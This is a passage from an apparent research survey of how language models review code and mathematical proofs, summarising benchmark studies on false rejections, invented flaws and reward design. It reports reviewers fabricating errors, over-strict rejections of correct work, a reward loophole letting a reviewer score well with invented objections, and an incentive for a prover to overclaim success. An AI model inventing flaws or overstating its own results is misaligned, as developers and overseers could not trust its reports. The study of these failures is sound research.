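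Before the extra training, all four models corrected fewer wrong answers when the same note appeared as the user's opinion rather than as a reference. The drop was 7 to 15 points on average. A reviewer that gives in to a user's unsupported doubts may therefore still give too little weight to a correct explanation from the same user.

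## Code reviews scored against known bugs

A prompt can make a reviewer more critical without suggesting a verdict, for example by asking for a long list of problems or for a fix. Studies of code with known bugs can measure the effect of such prompts. In most of the studies below, the reviewing model did not write the code, so the results may not apply to self-critique.

### CriticGPT

The earliest of these studies comes closest to self-critique. In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) trained a critic called CriticGPT to review Python code that ChatGPT had written. CriticGPT and ChatGPT started from the same partly trained model. CriticGPT saw only the user's question and ChatGPT's answer.

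The team used two sets of known bugs. For the first, contractors inserted subtle bugs into ChatGPT's answers, aiming for bugs that an existing critic sometimes missed. The second set contained mistakes ChatGPT had made itself and a human rater had already noticed. The inserted bugs were more severe on average and harder for people to spot.

Contractors then compared critiques without knowing who had written them. They preferred the model's critique to a human one in 63% of cases with natural bugs and in more than 80% with inserted bugs. CriticGPT also caught far more of the inserted bugs than the human reviewers, even though the reviewers could run the code and spent a median of about 50 minutes on each task. A preference is weaker evidence than a count of confirmed bugs, because contractors may still prefer a critique that describes one serious bug and invents another to one that finds only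 minor problems.

The more claims a critique made, the more likely it was to name the known bug, and the more likely it was to include an invented or trivial one. McAleese and colleagues built a search procedure to control this trade-off. It made the model quote passages from the answer and comment on each, generated 28 candidate critiques, and chose the one with the highest score:

score = predicted human rating + bonus × number of quoted passages

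A larger bonus produced longer critiques that missed fewer bugs but included more invented ones. The team did not know which setting would be best for training other models. People who edited CriticGPT's critiques did better than the model alone at any setting. They were about as thorough as the model but included fewer invented or trivial bugs, though more than people working without the model.

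CriticGPT also reviewed ChatGPT answers that a first rater had called flawless, most of which were not code. When it reported a problem, a person who read the critique agreed in 24% of cases that the answer deserved a substantially lower rating. Second raters who saw no critique marked down only 6% of these answers. CriticGPT therefore helped people find flaws that the first rater had missed, though most of its reports did not lead to a substantially lower rating.

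Both sets of test programs contained only code with known bugs. They could not show how often CriticGPT would reject a correct program.

### Does asking for a fix make models reject correct code?

In *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?* (March 2026), Jin and Chen tested whether five models, including GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5, could tell correct programs from buggy ones. They used more than 700 short programming problems from three benchmarks (HumanEval, MBPP and QuixBugs), with one correct and one buggy program for each. They gave the models the requirement and one program, which the models could not run. One prompt asked only whether the program met the requirement. A second also asked for an explanation, and a third asked for an explanation and a corrected program.

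GPT-4o rejected 26.2% of the correct HumanEval programs when asked only for a verdict and 73.2% when also asked for an explanation and a fix. On MBPP, its false rejection rate rose from 35.9% to 87.9%. Other models changed less. Gemini 2.0 Flash's rate rose from 25.6% to 34.1% on HumanEval, and Mistral Small rejected slightly fewer correct HumanEval programs when asked for an explanation but not a fix.

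Jin and Chen sorted 4,190 explanations that LLMs gave for rejecting correct programs. In nearly half (48.2%), the model claimed that the program's logic was wrong, often without giving an input on which it would fail. In another 14.1%, the model said the program broke a requirement that was not in the task. Complaints about style and efficiency were rare.

In November 2026, Farrag repeated the experiment in *What Do Explanations and Fixes Add to LLM Code Review?* with six newer models from six companies, including GPT-6 Luna and Claude Haiku 5.5. Farrag used the same programs and prompts, and added Java versions of the HumanEval programs. The table shows the percentage of supposedly correct programs that the models rejected.

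| Reviewers and labels | Verdict only | With explanation and fix |
|---|---|---|
| Jin and Chen's five models, original labels | 41.9 | 60.7 |
| Farrag's six models, original labels | 14.9 | 20.3 |
| Farrag's six models, after a first audit of the labels | 10.6 | 16.0 |
| Farrag's six models, after a search for counterexamples | 3.7 | 5.9 |

The first two rows give equal weight to each model and benchmark. The others pool all the verdicts and include the Java programs.

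All six models rejected more correct programs when asked for an explanation and a fix. The increase was 5.4 points after the first audit (95% confidence interval 4.0 to 6.7), compared with 18.8 points in the original study. Faulty labels do not explain the difference, because Farrag also found a 5.4-point increase with the original labels. The models, their settings and the system prompt all changed between the two studies, and the data can't separate their effects. The relative increases were closer. The longer prompt multiplied false rejections by about 1.5 in the original study and by 1.4 to 1.5 in the first two rows of Farrag's results.

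### "Correct" programs that were wrong

Faulty labels did inflate the measured rates of false rejection, and probably in both studies. Farrag found several problems in the benchmark files that Jin and Chen had released:

- The MBPP test code defined its checks but never ran them. Every program that loaded therefore passed, including 252 buggy ones. When Farrag ran the checks, 26 of the 533 "correct" entries failed and no buggy program passed.
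- The 533 MBPP entries covered only 91 different tasks, so the same correct program appeared about six times on average. Eight wrong programs counted 46 times.
- Of the buggy MBPP programs, 277 did not compile, mostly because of faulty indentation, which the prompt told reviewers to ignore. With the indentation restored, 28 of them matched an apparently correct program.

The first audit removed programs like these and left 424 that were supposedly correct. Farrag then searched for inputs that made them fail and found that 79 were defective. One task asked for the smallest number whose factorial is divisible by the input. For an input of 7, one of the defective programs returned 6, but 6! is 720, which is not divisible by 7. Rejecting this program would still have counted as a false rejection.

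Removing the defective programs lowered the false rejection rate to 3.7% when reviewers gave only a verdict and 5.9% when they also gave an explanation and a fix. These rates may be slightly too low because Farrag searched mainly among the programs that reviewers had rejected, so defective programs that every reviewer accepted may still count as correct. If programs that fail only at extreme numerical values are also counted as correct, the rates are 5.0% and 8.7%.

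False acceptance was 1.0% when the prompt asked for a verdict alone and 0.8% when it also asked for an explanation and a fix. Asking for the explanation and fix added some false alarms but hardly changed how many bugs the models caught. At these rates, about 65% of the rejections made with the longer prompt would be right if 10 of 100 programs were buggy, and about a quarter would be if only 2 were.

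### What the explanations and fixes were worth

In Farrag's study, other models read 3,643 reviews that had correctly rejected a buggy program, and judged that 99.5% of the explanations identified the planted bug. These models could see the difference between the buggy and correct versions. In checks, they correctly classified every test explanation, including 30 that blamed an unchanged line of the program. Nobody compared their judgements of the actual reviews with human judgements.

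The proposed fixes passed the task's tests in 93.1% of these reviews, but the rate was lower where the tests were stronger. On MBPP tasks, it was 98.0% with only the three original checks and 68.0% with a larger set of tests. Across the two strongest collections of tests, it was 85.1%.

Fixing a correct program is riskier. *What Do Explanations and Fixes Add to LLM Code Review?* counted 406 fixes to programs that were supposedly correct before the search for counterexamples, and 17.5% of the fixed programs failed the tests or did not run. Some of the original programs were defective, so the fixes may have improved them. Among the 121 fixes to programs that still counted as correct after the search, 28.9% damaged the program, though the confidence interval is wide (14.1% to 43.7%).

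These figures give rough values for the two rates that determine whether revision helps. If a developer applied every fix automatically, the right-to-wrong rate would be about 1.7%, since 5.9% of correct programs were falsely rejected and the fixes damaged 28.9% of those. The wrong-to-right rate would be about 84%, using the pass rate from the strongest tests. Revision would then raise the share of correct programs unless about 98% or more were already correct. If 90% were correct at first, about 97% would be correct afterwards.

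That result is far better than those of most experiments on unaided self-correction. However, the tasks are short, and these models can probably solve most of them from scratch, which would make someone else's planted bug easy to see. When a model leaves a bug in its own program, it has already failed the task once.

### What running the code added

Farrag also gave the reviewers outside feedback: the results of running the program on the examples in the requirement, with the expected and actual values. After the first audit, this lowered false rejection by 1.5 points. With the defective programs removed, the drop was 0.4 points, which could be due to chance.

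The examples probably helped so little because they seldom covered the disputed cases. When Farrag ran rejected programs and their proposed fixes on newly generated inputs, the two often behaved differently on cases absent from the examples, such as very large integers or non-English characters. In 64 rejections of "correct" Python programs, the fix and the program gave different outputs for an input that the requirement allowed. The requirement supported the fix in 57 of them.

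Jin and Chen proposed a filter based on the same kind of comparison. It runs the original program and the fix on tests and generated inputs, then reverses the rejection if they behave identically or if the fix fails where the original works. In their study, the filter cut the average false-rejection rate on HumanEval from 54.8% to 16.3%. In Farrag's replication, it cut the rate on Python programs from 12.5% to 8.6% but raised false acceptance from 0.8% to 1.2%. Many of the rejections it kept were justified, because the programs had been wrongly labelled correct.

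A reviewer that can run code does not necessarily test the flaw it reports. Farrag gave OpenAI's coding agent Codex, running GPT-6.2 Astra, permission to run Python while it reviewed 300 HumanEval programs. It ran commands in 171 reviews, but in 168 of them it first replaced the program with its own fix and tested only the fix. It ran the original program in one review. Codex accepted none of the 157 buggy programs but rejected 18.2% of the supposedly correct ones.

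### Reasoning before the verdict

*RTLReviewBench* found a similar pattern in Verilog, a language for designing computer chips. Twelve models reviewed 114 pairs of correct and buggy modules. For each review, the model saw the specification and one module but had no simulator. Qwen models, which were not among the reviewers, wrote most of the buggy modules, and engineers planted the bugs in the rest.

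Eleven of the twelve reviewers accepted at most 3.5% of the buggy modules. Their rates of rejecting correct modules varied much more, from 1.8% for Claude Haiku 5.5 to 58.8% for GPT-4.1. Some reviewers misapplied the rules of Verilog, while others invented requirements about timing or coding style. Sampling five answers and taking the majority did not help, because a model usually gave the same verdict all five times.

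The order of the answer mattered because, by default, the models had to give a verdict before explaining it. In 15 responses, a model gave one verdict and then reached the opposite conclusion in its explanation. For example, Gemma 4 declared a module correct, then rightly observed that it computed XOR instead of the specified XNOR and concluded that the module was buggy, but it had already given its verdict.

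*RTLReviewBench* separately tested the order of the reason and the verdict on three models that normally gave short answers. Moving the reason before the verdict raised accuracy by 8 points on average. Telling the models to trace the logic step by step did not help if the verdict still came first. With both changes, accuracy rose by 11 to 16 points, mostly because the models rejected fewer correct modules. Models that already reasoned at length changed little.

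All of Jin and Chen's prompts asked for the verdict first, so a model that does not reason beforehand may have rejected the code and then produced a flaw to support the rejection. This could help explain why the longer prompts did less harm in Farrag's replication, where the newer models ran with their default or high reasoning settings. Neither study tested this explanation.

*RTLReviewBench* also compared real bugs written by models with artificial ones made by changing a single operator or value, using 42 designs. The twelve reviewers missed 28 of 504 real bugs and 9 of 504 artificial ones, so studies that use artificial bugs may overstate how well reviewers find real ones.

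Faulty labels distorted these results too, but in the opposite direction. Six of the original 120 "buggy" modules contained no logical error and failed only because of how the simulator handled time. These six modules accounted for half of the bugs the reviewers had seemed to miss.

### Whole pull requests

Short programs come with a full description of what they should do, and the reviewer has only a few lines to read. Professional reviewers usually examine a **pull request**, a proposed change to a shared codebase that may touch many files. Whether the change contains a bug may depend on code outside it or on how the project is supposed to behave.

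Yang, He and colleagues (2026), in *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?*, built a benchmark called CRBugBench from 1,000 pull requests in 98 open-source projects. Half contained a bug that a human reviewer had pointed out before the change was merged. The other half contained a bug that people discovered after the merge, and the team traced it back to the change that probably introduced it. In a manual check of 40 bugs, 37 were real and could be found with the available information.

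The reviewing agents could search the whole codebase and run code, but they were not told whether the change contained a bug. They ranked their comments by severity, and three models then judged whether any comment described the known bug. Claude Opus 5 found 71.9% of the known bugs within its first five comments, while Claude Opus 4.6, released about five months earlier, found 47.7%.

All the agents that Yang and colleagues tested on two proprietary codebases did worse there than on open-source projects, by up to 25.5%. Only 22.8% of the proprietary bugs were visible in the changed lines, compared with 46.1% of the open-source ones. This difference explained about a fifth of the gap. The proprietary bugs may also require more specialised knowledge, and the models may have seen some of the open-source code, or its later repairs, during training.

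The agents usually found the right file but often missed the bug in it. Across six leading models, the agent opened the file with the bug in 95.6% of reviews, commented on that file in 80.2%, and described the bug in 56.2%. Running code made up only about 8% of the agents' steps. Some relied on what the code's author had written. In one task from the Selenium project, every model approved a faulty condition because a code comment and the description of the change both stated the intended behaviour, which the code did not implement. In another task, Claude Opus 5 used the faulty line as its standard for judging the rest of the file.

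Having a second agent revise GPT-5.6 Sol's review improved it modestly but roughly doubled the cost. The share of known bugs caught rose from 65.6% to 67.1% for bugs discovered before the merge and from 49.0% to 52.0% for those discovered later. A prompt that asked for a more comprehensive review helped more, raising the two figures to 71.3% and 54.0% at about the original cost.

### Why one benchmark reports 72% and another 33%

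*CR-Bench* (Pereira, Sinha and colleagues, 2026) is a similar benchmark built from bugs that users had reported in open-source Python projects. *CR-Bench-v2* (Pereira, Sinha and colleagues, 2026), a revised evaluation published in November, used 174 pull requests with one known bug each. The best systems found only about a third of the bugs. Google's commercial reviewer, Gemini Code Assist, found 8.1%.

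The two benchmarks seem to disagree sharply, but they tested different models and different kinds of bug. All the bugs in CR-Bench came to light after the merge, so the fairest comparison is with that half of CRBugBench. GPT-5-mini took part in both:

| Reviewer | Benchmark | When people found the bugs | Bugs the model found |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini, one pass | CR-Bench-v2 | After the merge | 23.4% |
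| GPT-5-mini, revising its own review | CR-Bench-v2 | After the merge | 33.7% |
| GPT-5-mini | CRBugBench | After the merge | 33.4% |
| Claude Opus 5 | CRBugBench | After the merge | 64.2% |
| Claude Opus 5 | CRBugBench | Before the merge | 79.6% |

On bugs that human reviewers had missed, GPT-5-mini scored almost the same in CRBugBench as it did in CR-Bench-v2 when it could revise its review there. Most of the gap between the headline figures therefore seems to come from the stronger model in CRBugBench. A smaller part comes from including bugs that a human reviewer had already noticed, which are easier to find.

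GPT-5-mini's results match partly by coincidence, because the test conditions also differed in ways that could cancel out. In CR-Bench-v2, the model saw the changed lines and a description but could not search the codebase or run anything. However, a match anywhere in its review counted, while CRBugBench considered only the first five comments. The projects and judging models also differed.

CRBugBench can't show whether agents review code better than people do. Its design fixes the human score at 50%, regardless of skill, because human reviewers caught half of its bugs and missed the other half. Yang and colleagues calculate that people and Claude Opus 5 together would catch 82.1% of the bugs, which is the average of 100% for the bugs people caught and Claude's 64.2% for the bugs they missed.

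### Comments that match no known bug

These benchmarks measure recall fairly well, at least for bugs that somebody eventually noticed. They measure precision badly, because a comment that describes something other than the known bug may be invented, true but trivial, or about a real bug that nobody has recorded.

In the first version of CR-Bench, 3.6% of GPT-5.2's comments described the known bug. GPT-5.2 wrote about 7.6 comments per pull request, and each pull request had one known bug, so this figure would have been only about 13% even if GPT-5.2 had found every known bug and made no false claims. In CRBugBench, roughly one in eight of Claude Opus 5's comments matched the known bug, and the benchmark does not classify the rest.

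The same gap makes it hard to judge a prompt that produces longer reviews. When Yang and colleagues asked Claude Opus 5 to be more comprehensive, its reviews grew from about six comments to about ten, but the share of known bugs in the first five comments hardly changed. The extra comments could be mostly noise, or they could include real bugs that the benchmark does not list. Farrag found 79 unrecorded defects among 424 short programs that had already passed an audit, so large pull requests very probably contain some too.

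Pereira and colleagues tried to solve the problem by having a model sort every comment into three groups: those that identify the known bug, valid suggestions about something else, and noise. Their usefulness rate is the share of comments in the first two groups. Valid suggestions can include matters of style, so even a reliable usefulness rate would not measure what share of the reported bugs are real.

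The share of comments rated useful depends heavily on the judge. GPT-5.4 rated 95.5% of GPT-5-mini's comments as useful, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 rated 74.8% of the same comments as useful and DeepSeek V4 Flash rated 36.6%. The three judges agreed much more closely on the share of known bugs those comments had found, which they put between 21.3% and 25.9%. Human experts also often disagreed when three of them labelled 60 comments, with pairs agreeing on between 48% and 75% of the labels.

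The effect of revision on usefulness also changed between the two versions. In both, GPT-5.2 reviewed the changes, then reread its own review and looked for bugs it had missed, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 judged the comments. In both versions, revision raised the share of known bugs found, but it lowered the usefulness rate from 83.6% to 66.1% in the first and raised it from 81.7% to 89.5% in *CR-Bench-v2*. The judge's instructions in the second version were to call a comment noise only if it seemed really annoying or unhelpful. This may have hidden some invented flaws, but it is unclear whether it caused the reversal.

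Developers' reactions are another way to sort the unmatched comments, though a developer can ignore a real bug or accept an unnecessary change. Searching for counterexamples, as Farrag did, is more reliable and practical for a short function with a written requirement. For a change spread over many files, a reviewer may first have to work out what the program was supposed to do.

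## Proof reviews compared with expert and formal judgement

Most studies of proof review compare the model's judgement with that of experts, because a mathematical proof in ordinary language can't be tested by running it, which is how a code reviewer can settle many disputes. Checking the final answer helps little, because an invalid argument can still reach the right answer, and many proof problems have no final answer.

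### How a wrong proof can look right

A single false step can ruin an otherwise sound proof. Banerjee and Bhattacharjee (2026), in *Failure Modes of Large Language Models on Research-Level Mathematics*, studied models' attempts at First Proof, a set of ten questions from mathematicians' unpublished research. One question asked whether two probability measures from quantum field theory are equivalent, meaning that they assign zero probability to the same events. The measures are not equivalent, but the model started from a false claim about one of them, which it called "a fundamental result in constructive field theory", and reasoned validly from it to the conclusion that they are. It cited no source that a reviewer could look up.

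Another proof attempt failed even though each step was correct. The model proved that a surface could be smoothed near each of its corners, but never showed that the smoothed pieces fit together.

Banerjee and Bhattacharjee then had Gemini 2.5 Flash write eight proofs for three of the questions, and found at least one unsupported key claim in every proof. They also tried to find such claims automatically, by searching for phrases like "well-known" and "standard argument" and asking another model to judge each match. The five claims this method flagged were all unsupported, but they came from only four of the proofs. The other four proofs contained no such phrases and applied a real theorem or rule where it does not hold. These eight proofs from an older model illustrate the problem but don't show how common it is.

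### Rewarding a reviewer for errors that exist

A reviewer trained only to give the right score can learn to invent errors. Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeekMath-V2*, trained a model to review proofs of competition problems that another DeepSeek model had written. The reviewer saw the problem, the proof and a marking guide, but no reference solution. It listed the errors it found and gave the proof a score: 1 for a complete and rigorous proof, 0.5 for minor errors or omissions, and 0 for a fatal flaw. If the reviewer's score was *s*′ and the experts' score was *s*, it earned:

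score reward = 1 − |*s*′ − *s*|

Suppose a proof divides by a quantity that could be zero, and experts score it 0. A reviewer that also gives 0 earns the full reward of 1, even if it overlooks the division and objects to a correct inequality instead.

To close this loophole, Shao and colleagues had experts grade the reviewer's critiques. The grade, also 0, 0.5 or 1, reflected whether the named errors existed and justified the score. They trained a second model, the **meta-verifier**, to predict these grades, and changed the reviewer's reward to:

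reward = format × score reward × critique grade

The format term is 1 if the response has the required layout and 0 otherwise. If the meta-verifier detects that the objection to the inequality is invented and scores the critique 0, the whole reward is now 0.

On proofs kept out of training, the average critique grade rose from 0.85 to 0.96, and the reviewer's scores stayed as accurate as before. But the meta-verifier supplied both the reward and the final grades, so part of the rise could come from the reviewer learning what the meta-verifier accepts.

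### Training the prover to review itself

Shao and colleagues found that their prover, the model that writes the proofs, tended to declare its own proofs correct even when the separate reviewer easily found flaws. They then trained it to write a proof, review it and score it. The trained reviewer scored the proof, and its judgement of the self-review supplied the critique grade:

reward = format × (0.76 × proof score + 0.24 × score reward × critique grade)

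Here the score reward measures how close the prover's own score is to the reviewer's. The table shows the reward when the response is correctly formatted and, if the critique's accuracy affects the reward, the critique is accurate.

| Reviewer's score for the proof | Prover's score for its own proof | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1.00 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.76 |
| 0 | 0 | 0.24 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 |

A prover that can't solve the problem gets a higher reward if it reports failure. But if the critique grade is the same either way, the formula favors claiming success whenever success is more likely than not. For example, if the prover estimates that its proof has a 60% chance of scoring 1 and a 40% chance of scoring 0, claiming a perfect proof adds 0.144 to its expected reward, while reporting failure adds 0.096.

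Shao and colleagues let the trained prover revise its proofs of olympiad problems up to seven times, stopping when it gave itself full marks. Average quality rose with more revisions, according to their own reviewer. For the hardest problems, they used a larger search that started with 64 proofs of each problem, and the model reviewed each proof 64 times. They paired the best proofs with reviews, favouring reviews that reported errors, and had the model write a revised proof from each pair. The search ended when a proof passed all 64 reviews or after 16 rounds.

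The contest results are the strongest evidence in the study because human experts graded the final proofs. The model solved five of the six problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad and scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam, an undergraduate competition in which the best human score was 90. The proofs of fully solved problems had passed all 64 reviews, and when the model failed, it had usually identified real flaws in its proof. A model can therefore learn to review its own competition proofs well. However, the scores don't show how much the critiques contributed, because the search also gave the model a very large number of attempts.

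### How closely models agree with experts

Ospanov, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Reliably Grade Olympiad Proofs?*, planted errors in reference solutions to the six problems of the 2025 USA Mathematical Olympiad. Two experts graded the resulting 48 solutions from 0 to 7. The study measured agreement with quadratic weighted kappa, which penalises large differences in grade much more than small ones. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means the agreement expected by chance.

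Agreement between the experts was 0.76. They gave the same grade 58% of the time and were within one point of each other 85% of the time. No model's agreement with the experts reached 0.70, even when it had a reference solution and a marking scheme. The best model reached 0.53 without these aids, which are also unavailable to a model reviewing its own proof of a new result.

Even with the marking scheme, Gemini 3 Pro graded about 1.4 points too high on average and Kimi K2.5 more than 2 points too high, while DeepSeek-V4-Flash graded 0.6 points too low. Taking the most common of 16 grades improved agreement by only about 5% over a single grade. Ospanov and colleagues did better by having the model argue for each possible grade and then judge those arguments. This raised Gemini's agreement from 0.45 to 0.63, but DeepSeek's only from 0.64 to 0.66. All these figures come from six problems, and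 a correct grade does not show that the model found the planted error.

Kong, Wu and colleagues (2026) also checked which errors the reviewers named in *ADVANCEDMATHBENCH*. They collected 888 model-written proofs for undergraduate and doctoral exam problems. Experts marked the errors in each proof and separated fatal errors from those that a small correction would fix. Reviewing models saw only the problem and the proof. Kong and colleagues scored each review twice, first on the verdict alone, then giving credit only if the explanation also matched the experts' analysis. Another model made this comparison and agreed with human assessors 96.7% of the time. All figures in the table are percentages.

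| Reviewer | Valid proofs accepted | Invalid proofs rejected | Invalid proofs rejected with a matching explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, highest reasoning setting | 78.9 | 73.3 | 55.1 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 78.1 | 70.6 | 55.8 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 94.0 | 49.0 | 39.1 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 96.4 | 37.9 | 35.0 |

About a quarter of GPT-5.5's correct rejections therefore came with a wrong or incomplete explanation, a far larger share than in Farrag's study of short programs. Not all of these explanations contained invented flaws, since a reviewer could also lose credit by naming a real slip but missing the fatal error. When Claude rejected a proof, its explanation matched more often, but it accepted most of the invalid proofs.

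GPT-5.5 wrongly rejected 95 valid proofs. In 94 of them it was too strict, for example by treating a customary omission or a harmless choice of notation as a serious error. Many objections to valid proofs may therefore concern real but unimportant details. GPT-5.5 also accepted 112 invalid proofs, 99 of which had faulty reasoning or an incomplete structure.

These error rates are probably higher than they would be on ordinary proofs, because Kong and colleagues kept proofs on which another model's repeated verdicts disagreed and removed those that were easy to judge.

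They also compared models' skill at proving and reviewing on 31 doctoral-level problems. Across 11 models, better provers tended to reject more of the invalid proofs (a rank correlation of 0.78) but also to accept fewer of the valid ones (−0.49), although the second correlation could be chance with so few models. Skill at proving was therefore only weakly correlated with overall skill at reviewing (0.21).

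Kong and colleagues tested the idea behind DeepSeek's meta-verifier on a smaller model. When they rewarded the model only for correct verdicts, it rejected 67.3% of the invalid proofs in a set of 94 proofs kept out of training. Rewarding its explanations as well raised this to 72.1%, a difference of fewer than five proofs. At the end of training, they got a bigger gain by accepting a proof only if the model accepted it in all eight reviews. This raised the share of invalid proofs rejected from 77.0% to 85.0%, while the share of valid proofs accepted fell only from 81.4% to 79.4%.

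### Checking one step or one objection at a time

In *Evaluating Research-Level Math Proofs via Strict Step-Level Verification*, Sun (2026) built an agent that writes out the details of every step of a proof and records which premises come from the proof, which from the literature, and which are routine. It accepts a step only if every outside result has a proof or a precise source.

Sun tested the agent on 21 AI-written proofs from First Proof, 11 of which experts had judged valid and 10 invalid. The agent rejected all 10 invalid proofs but failed to verify 3 of the valid ones. A simpler version, which read the proof one sentence at a time, correctly judged 9 valid and 9 invalid proofs. The agent was therefore stricter than the simpler version but no more accurate overall, since both judged 18 of the 21 proofs correctly.

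Two of the agent's three mistakes were objections to the same detail. The problem's definition allowed a matrix to have zeros on its diagonal, which would make a later step divide by zero. The experts had accepted the proofs because specialists assume that these entries are positive. Whether such an objection counts as an invented flaw depends on the intended reader.

The proofs and expert comments had also been public for some time. When Sun asked Gemini 3.1 Pro to find any flaws or gaps, it judged all 21 proofs correctly. Sun suspects that Gemini's developers had trained it on First Proof material, so its perfect score may not reflect skill at reviewing.

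Nie, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review*, separated finding possible errors from judging them. A model first looks for possible errors in the whole proof and in smaller parts of it. With the full proof in view, it then votes several times on whether each objection identifies a real error that is serious enough to invalidate the proof. The system rejects the proof if any one objection gets enough votes.

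The open model gpt-oss-120b was much better at judging single objections to research-level proofs (AUROC 0.90) than at judging whole proofs (0.68). These figures describe different tasks, so they are only indirect evidence that the new method works. Nie and colleagues also compared the method directly with a vote among 16 ordinary reviews. When each was allowed to reject at most 5% of the valid proofs, the new method rejected 58.0% of the invalid ones and the vote rejected 35.9%. They chose the cut-offs using the test proofs, so both methods might do worse on new proofs.

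With stronger models, the method found mistakes in all 11 OpenAI mathematics preprints it reviewed. Human experts confirmed the mistakes, though the papers' main conclusions still held after the mistakes were corrected. In another paper, it found a mistake that human reviewers and 12 rounds of review by leading models had missed. These cases show that a model can find real flaws in advanced work, but they do not show what share of the flaws it reports are real.

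### Critics inside systems that prove new results

AI systems can prove difficult theorems despite reviewing proofs poorly in these studies. An OpenAI model disproved Paul Erdős's unit distance conjecture, which had been open for 80 years. The method of Nie and colleagues, paired with a problem-solving agent, helped prove three open conjectures in relative Langlands duality. *Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification* (Barkallah, Bailey and colleagues, 2026) cites an earlier finding that Gemini Deep Think, which reached gold-medal level at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, was only 50% accurate at grading olympiad proofs. A prover can succeed by producing one valid proof among many failures, as long as a person or a program can recognise it.

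In *ProofCouncil* (Schmitt, Gehrunger and colleagues, 2026), one copy of GPT-5.5 Pro writes a proof and another criticises it. The critic keeps its conversation history for three rounds before a fresh copy replaces it. A proof must also pass a fresh critic before the system returns it as a solution. The proof-writing copy can query other models and run computer algebra.

The system attempted the ten problems in First Proof's second batch, and human referees judged the results. On one problem, the critic with the history accepted the proof at seven iterations, but a fresh critic rejected every version. The referees agreed with the fresh critic that the proof was incomplete. Song's experiments with planted errors had found little difference between a fresh session and the original conversation. In this single case, though, whether the system accepted a flawed proof depended on which critic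 reviewed it. The critic with the history may have accepted the proof because the author had answered its previous objections.

On another problem, a critic accepted a proof that relied on a technical claim that was neither proved nor supported by the cited papers. On a third, the critic rejected every version of a proof that the referees judged correct but in need of minor revisions.

Schmitt and colleagues later gave the wrongly accepted proof to GPT-5.5 Pro again. It partly identified the weak point but underestimated how serious it was, recommending only minor revisions. After seeing a human solution, it recommended major revisions, and after reading the referees' reports, it agreed that the central claim had no proof.

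The referees found six of the system's proofs correct up to minor revisions. The system submitted nothing for one problem because of technical errors. On the other nine, a single query to GPT-5.5 Pro solved four, at about $12 per problem compared with $350 for the full system. The full system's two extra solutions can't be credited to the critic alone, because it also had more attempts, other models and more computation.

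A critic that misreads the problem in the same way as the author is unlikely to notice the mistake. Schmitt and colleagues also ran the system on open problems from researchers, and experts gave feedback on 21 of its outputs. Two had solved an easier version of the problem. The experts found no false proofs among the outputs that claimed to solve the problem as stated.

*QED* (An, Ye and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar system for research problems. Early versions used the same model to write and review proofs in separate calls, and the reviewer often missed subtle flaws. An and colleagues attribute this to shared habits of reasoning, but they observed the problem during development and do not report a measured comparison.

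Their later results suggest that a model can review its own proofs reliably if the review is thorough enough. The final version of the review first compares the proved statement with the original problem word by word, because provers had sometimes changed a condition or proved only a special case. It then checks every citation against its source and, if the proof passes, examines each step. With GPT-5.5 as both prover and reviewer, the system accepted 17 of 214 proofs, and experts accepted all 17. If the cases were independent, the true error rate among accepted proofs could still be almost 20%. The result also doesn't show how many of the 197 rejected proofs were valid.

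### Reviews that become part of the search

Some systems save results from failed attempts for later use, so a reviewer's comments can affect more than the proof under review. In *VIVA LA VIDA*, Xu, Zheng and Han (2026) traced this in a system working on the open problem of how much of a two-way exchange an adversary can erase before the message is lost. GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro reviewed each claimed solution, and all three had to approve it.

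None of the 12 claimed solutions passed, but in 10 cases Claude's review had failed for technical reasons. The system recorded an error or an unreadable response as a rejection, so even a perfect proof would have been rejected in those cases. Someone who saw only the verdicts could have mistaken this for strict reviewing.

Gemini approved three attempts that GPT rejected. Each was presented as a solution to the problem, so with Gemini as the only reviewer, the system would have announced a solution three times. Ten of the 12 attempts came from the run in which Gemini was also the prover, so Gemini approved at least one proof from its own run. No expert assessed these three attempts, so the case for GPT's rejections depends on another model's judgement.

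The system also extracted mathematical statements from proofs and reviews and stored them for later attempts. Of the 93 statements it added, 24 came from reviews of rejected proofs. In one review, a model corrected a proof's arithmetic, noting that *p* = 1/2 − *p*/8 gives *p* = 4/9 instead of 5/8. The system stored this correction as a standalone result, without recording that the equation came from a rejected argument. The stored result could therefore mislead a later prover, even though the review had found a real flaw and explained it correctly.

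Statements from these reviews appeared in 174 of the 1,469 answers (11.8%) that the store gave to provers. Xu and colleagues did not measure whether the statements made later proofs worse.

### What a proof assistant settles

A proof assistant such as Lean avoids much of this uncertainty because a small program, the kernel, checks every step of the formal proof. *Theorist Toolbox* (2026), a paper on tools for AI-assisted economic theory, recommends a check that "the prover cannot satisfy by agreement". It cites BrokenMath, a test that asked models to prove false theorems. The best model wrote a confident "proof" about 29% of the time. Lean would not accept a complete proof of a false theorem unless the theorem was misstated or the author had added a false assumption.

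Most research proofs have not been formalised. Barkallah and colleagues note that Lean's libraries lack much of modern mathematics and that formalising a research result can take experts months or years. They tested a compromise in which a model rewrites the proof as small modules, each with its own premises and conclusion, and then checks each module separately. In 100 mathematics papers containing 109 errors that their authors later corrected, this method found more of the errors than a direct review did. But the reviewer is still a language model, and the rewriting can change the argument.

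The formal statement can still differ from the one the author meant. In Lean, for example, subtracting a larger natural number from a smaller one gives 0. Suppose someone wants to prove that a natural number a is never smaller than another, b, and writes this as a - b ≥ 0. That statement is true for all values of a and b, so the kernel will accept a proof of it even if the original claim is false.

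A result from ProofCouncil shows how a formal check can also cover only part of a theorem. Take a set of *n* positive integers, and divide each number *a* by its greatest common divisor with each number *b* in the set. Erdős asked how few different values this can produce. Call the minimum *h*(*n*). The best published upper bound grew like *n*^(2/3), and ProofCouncil proved that the right exponent is 1/2:

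log *h*(*n*) / log *n* → 1/2 as *n* grows

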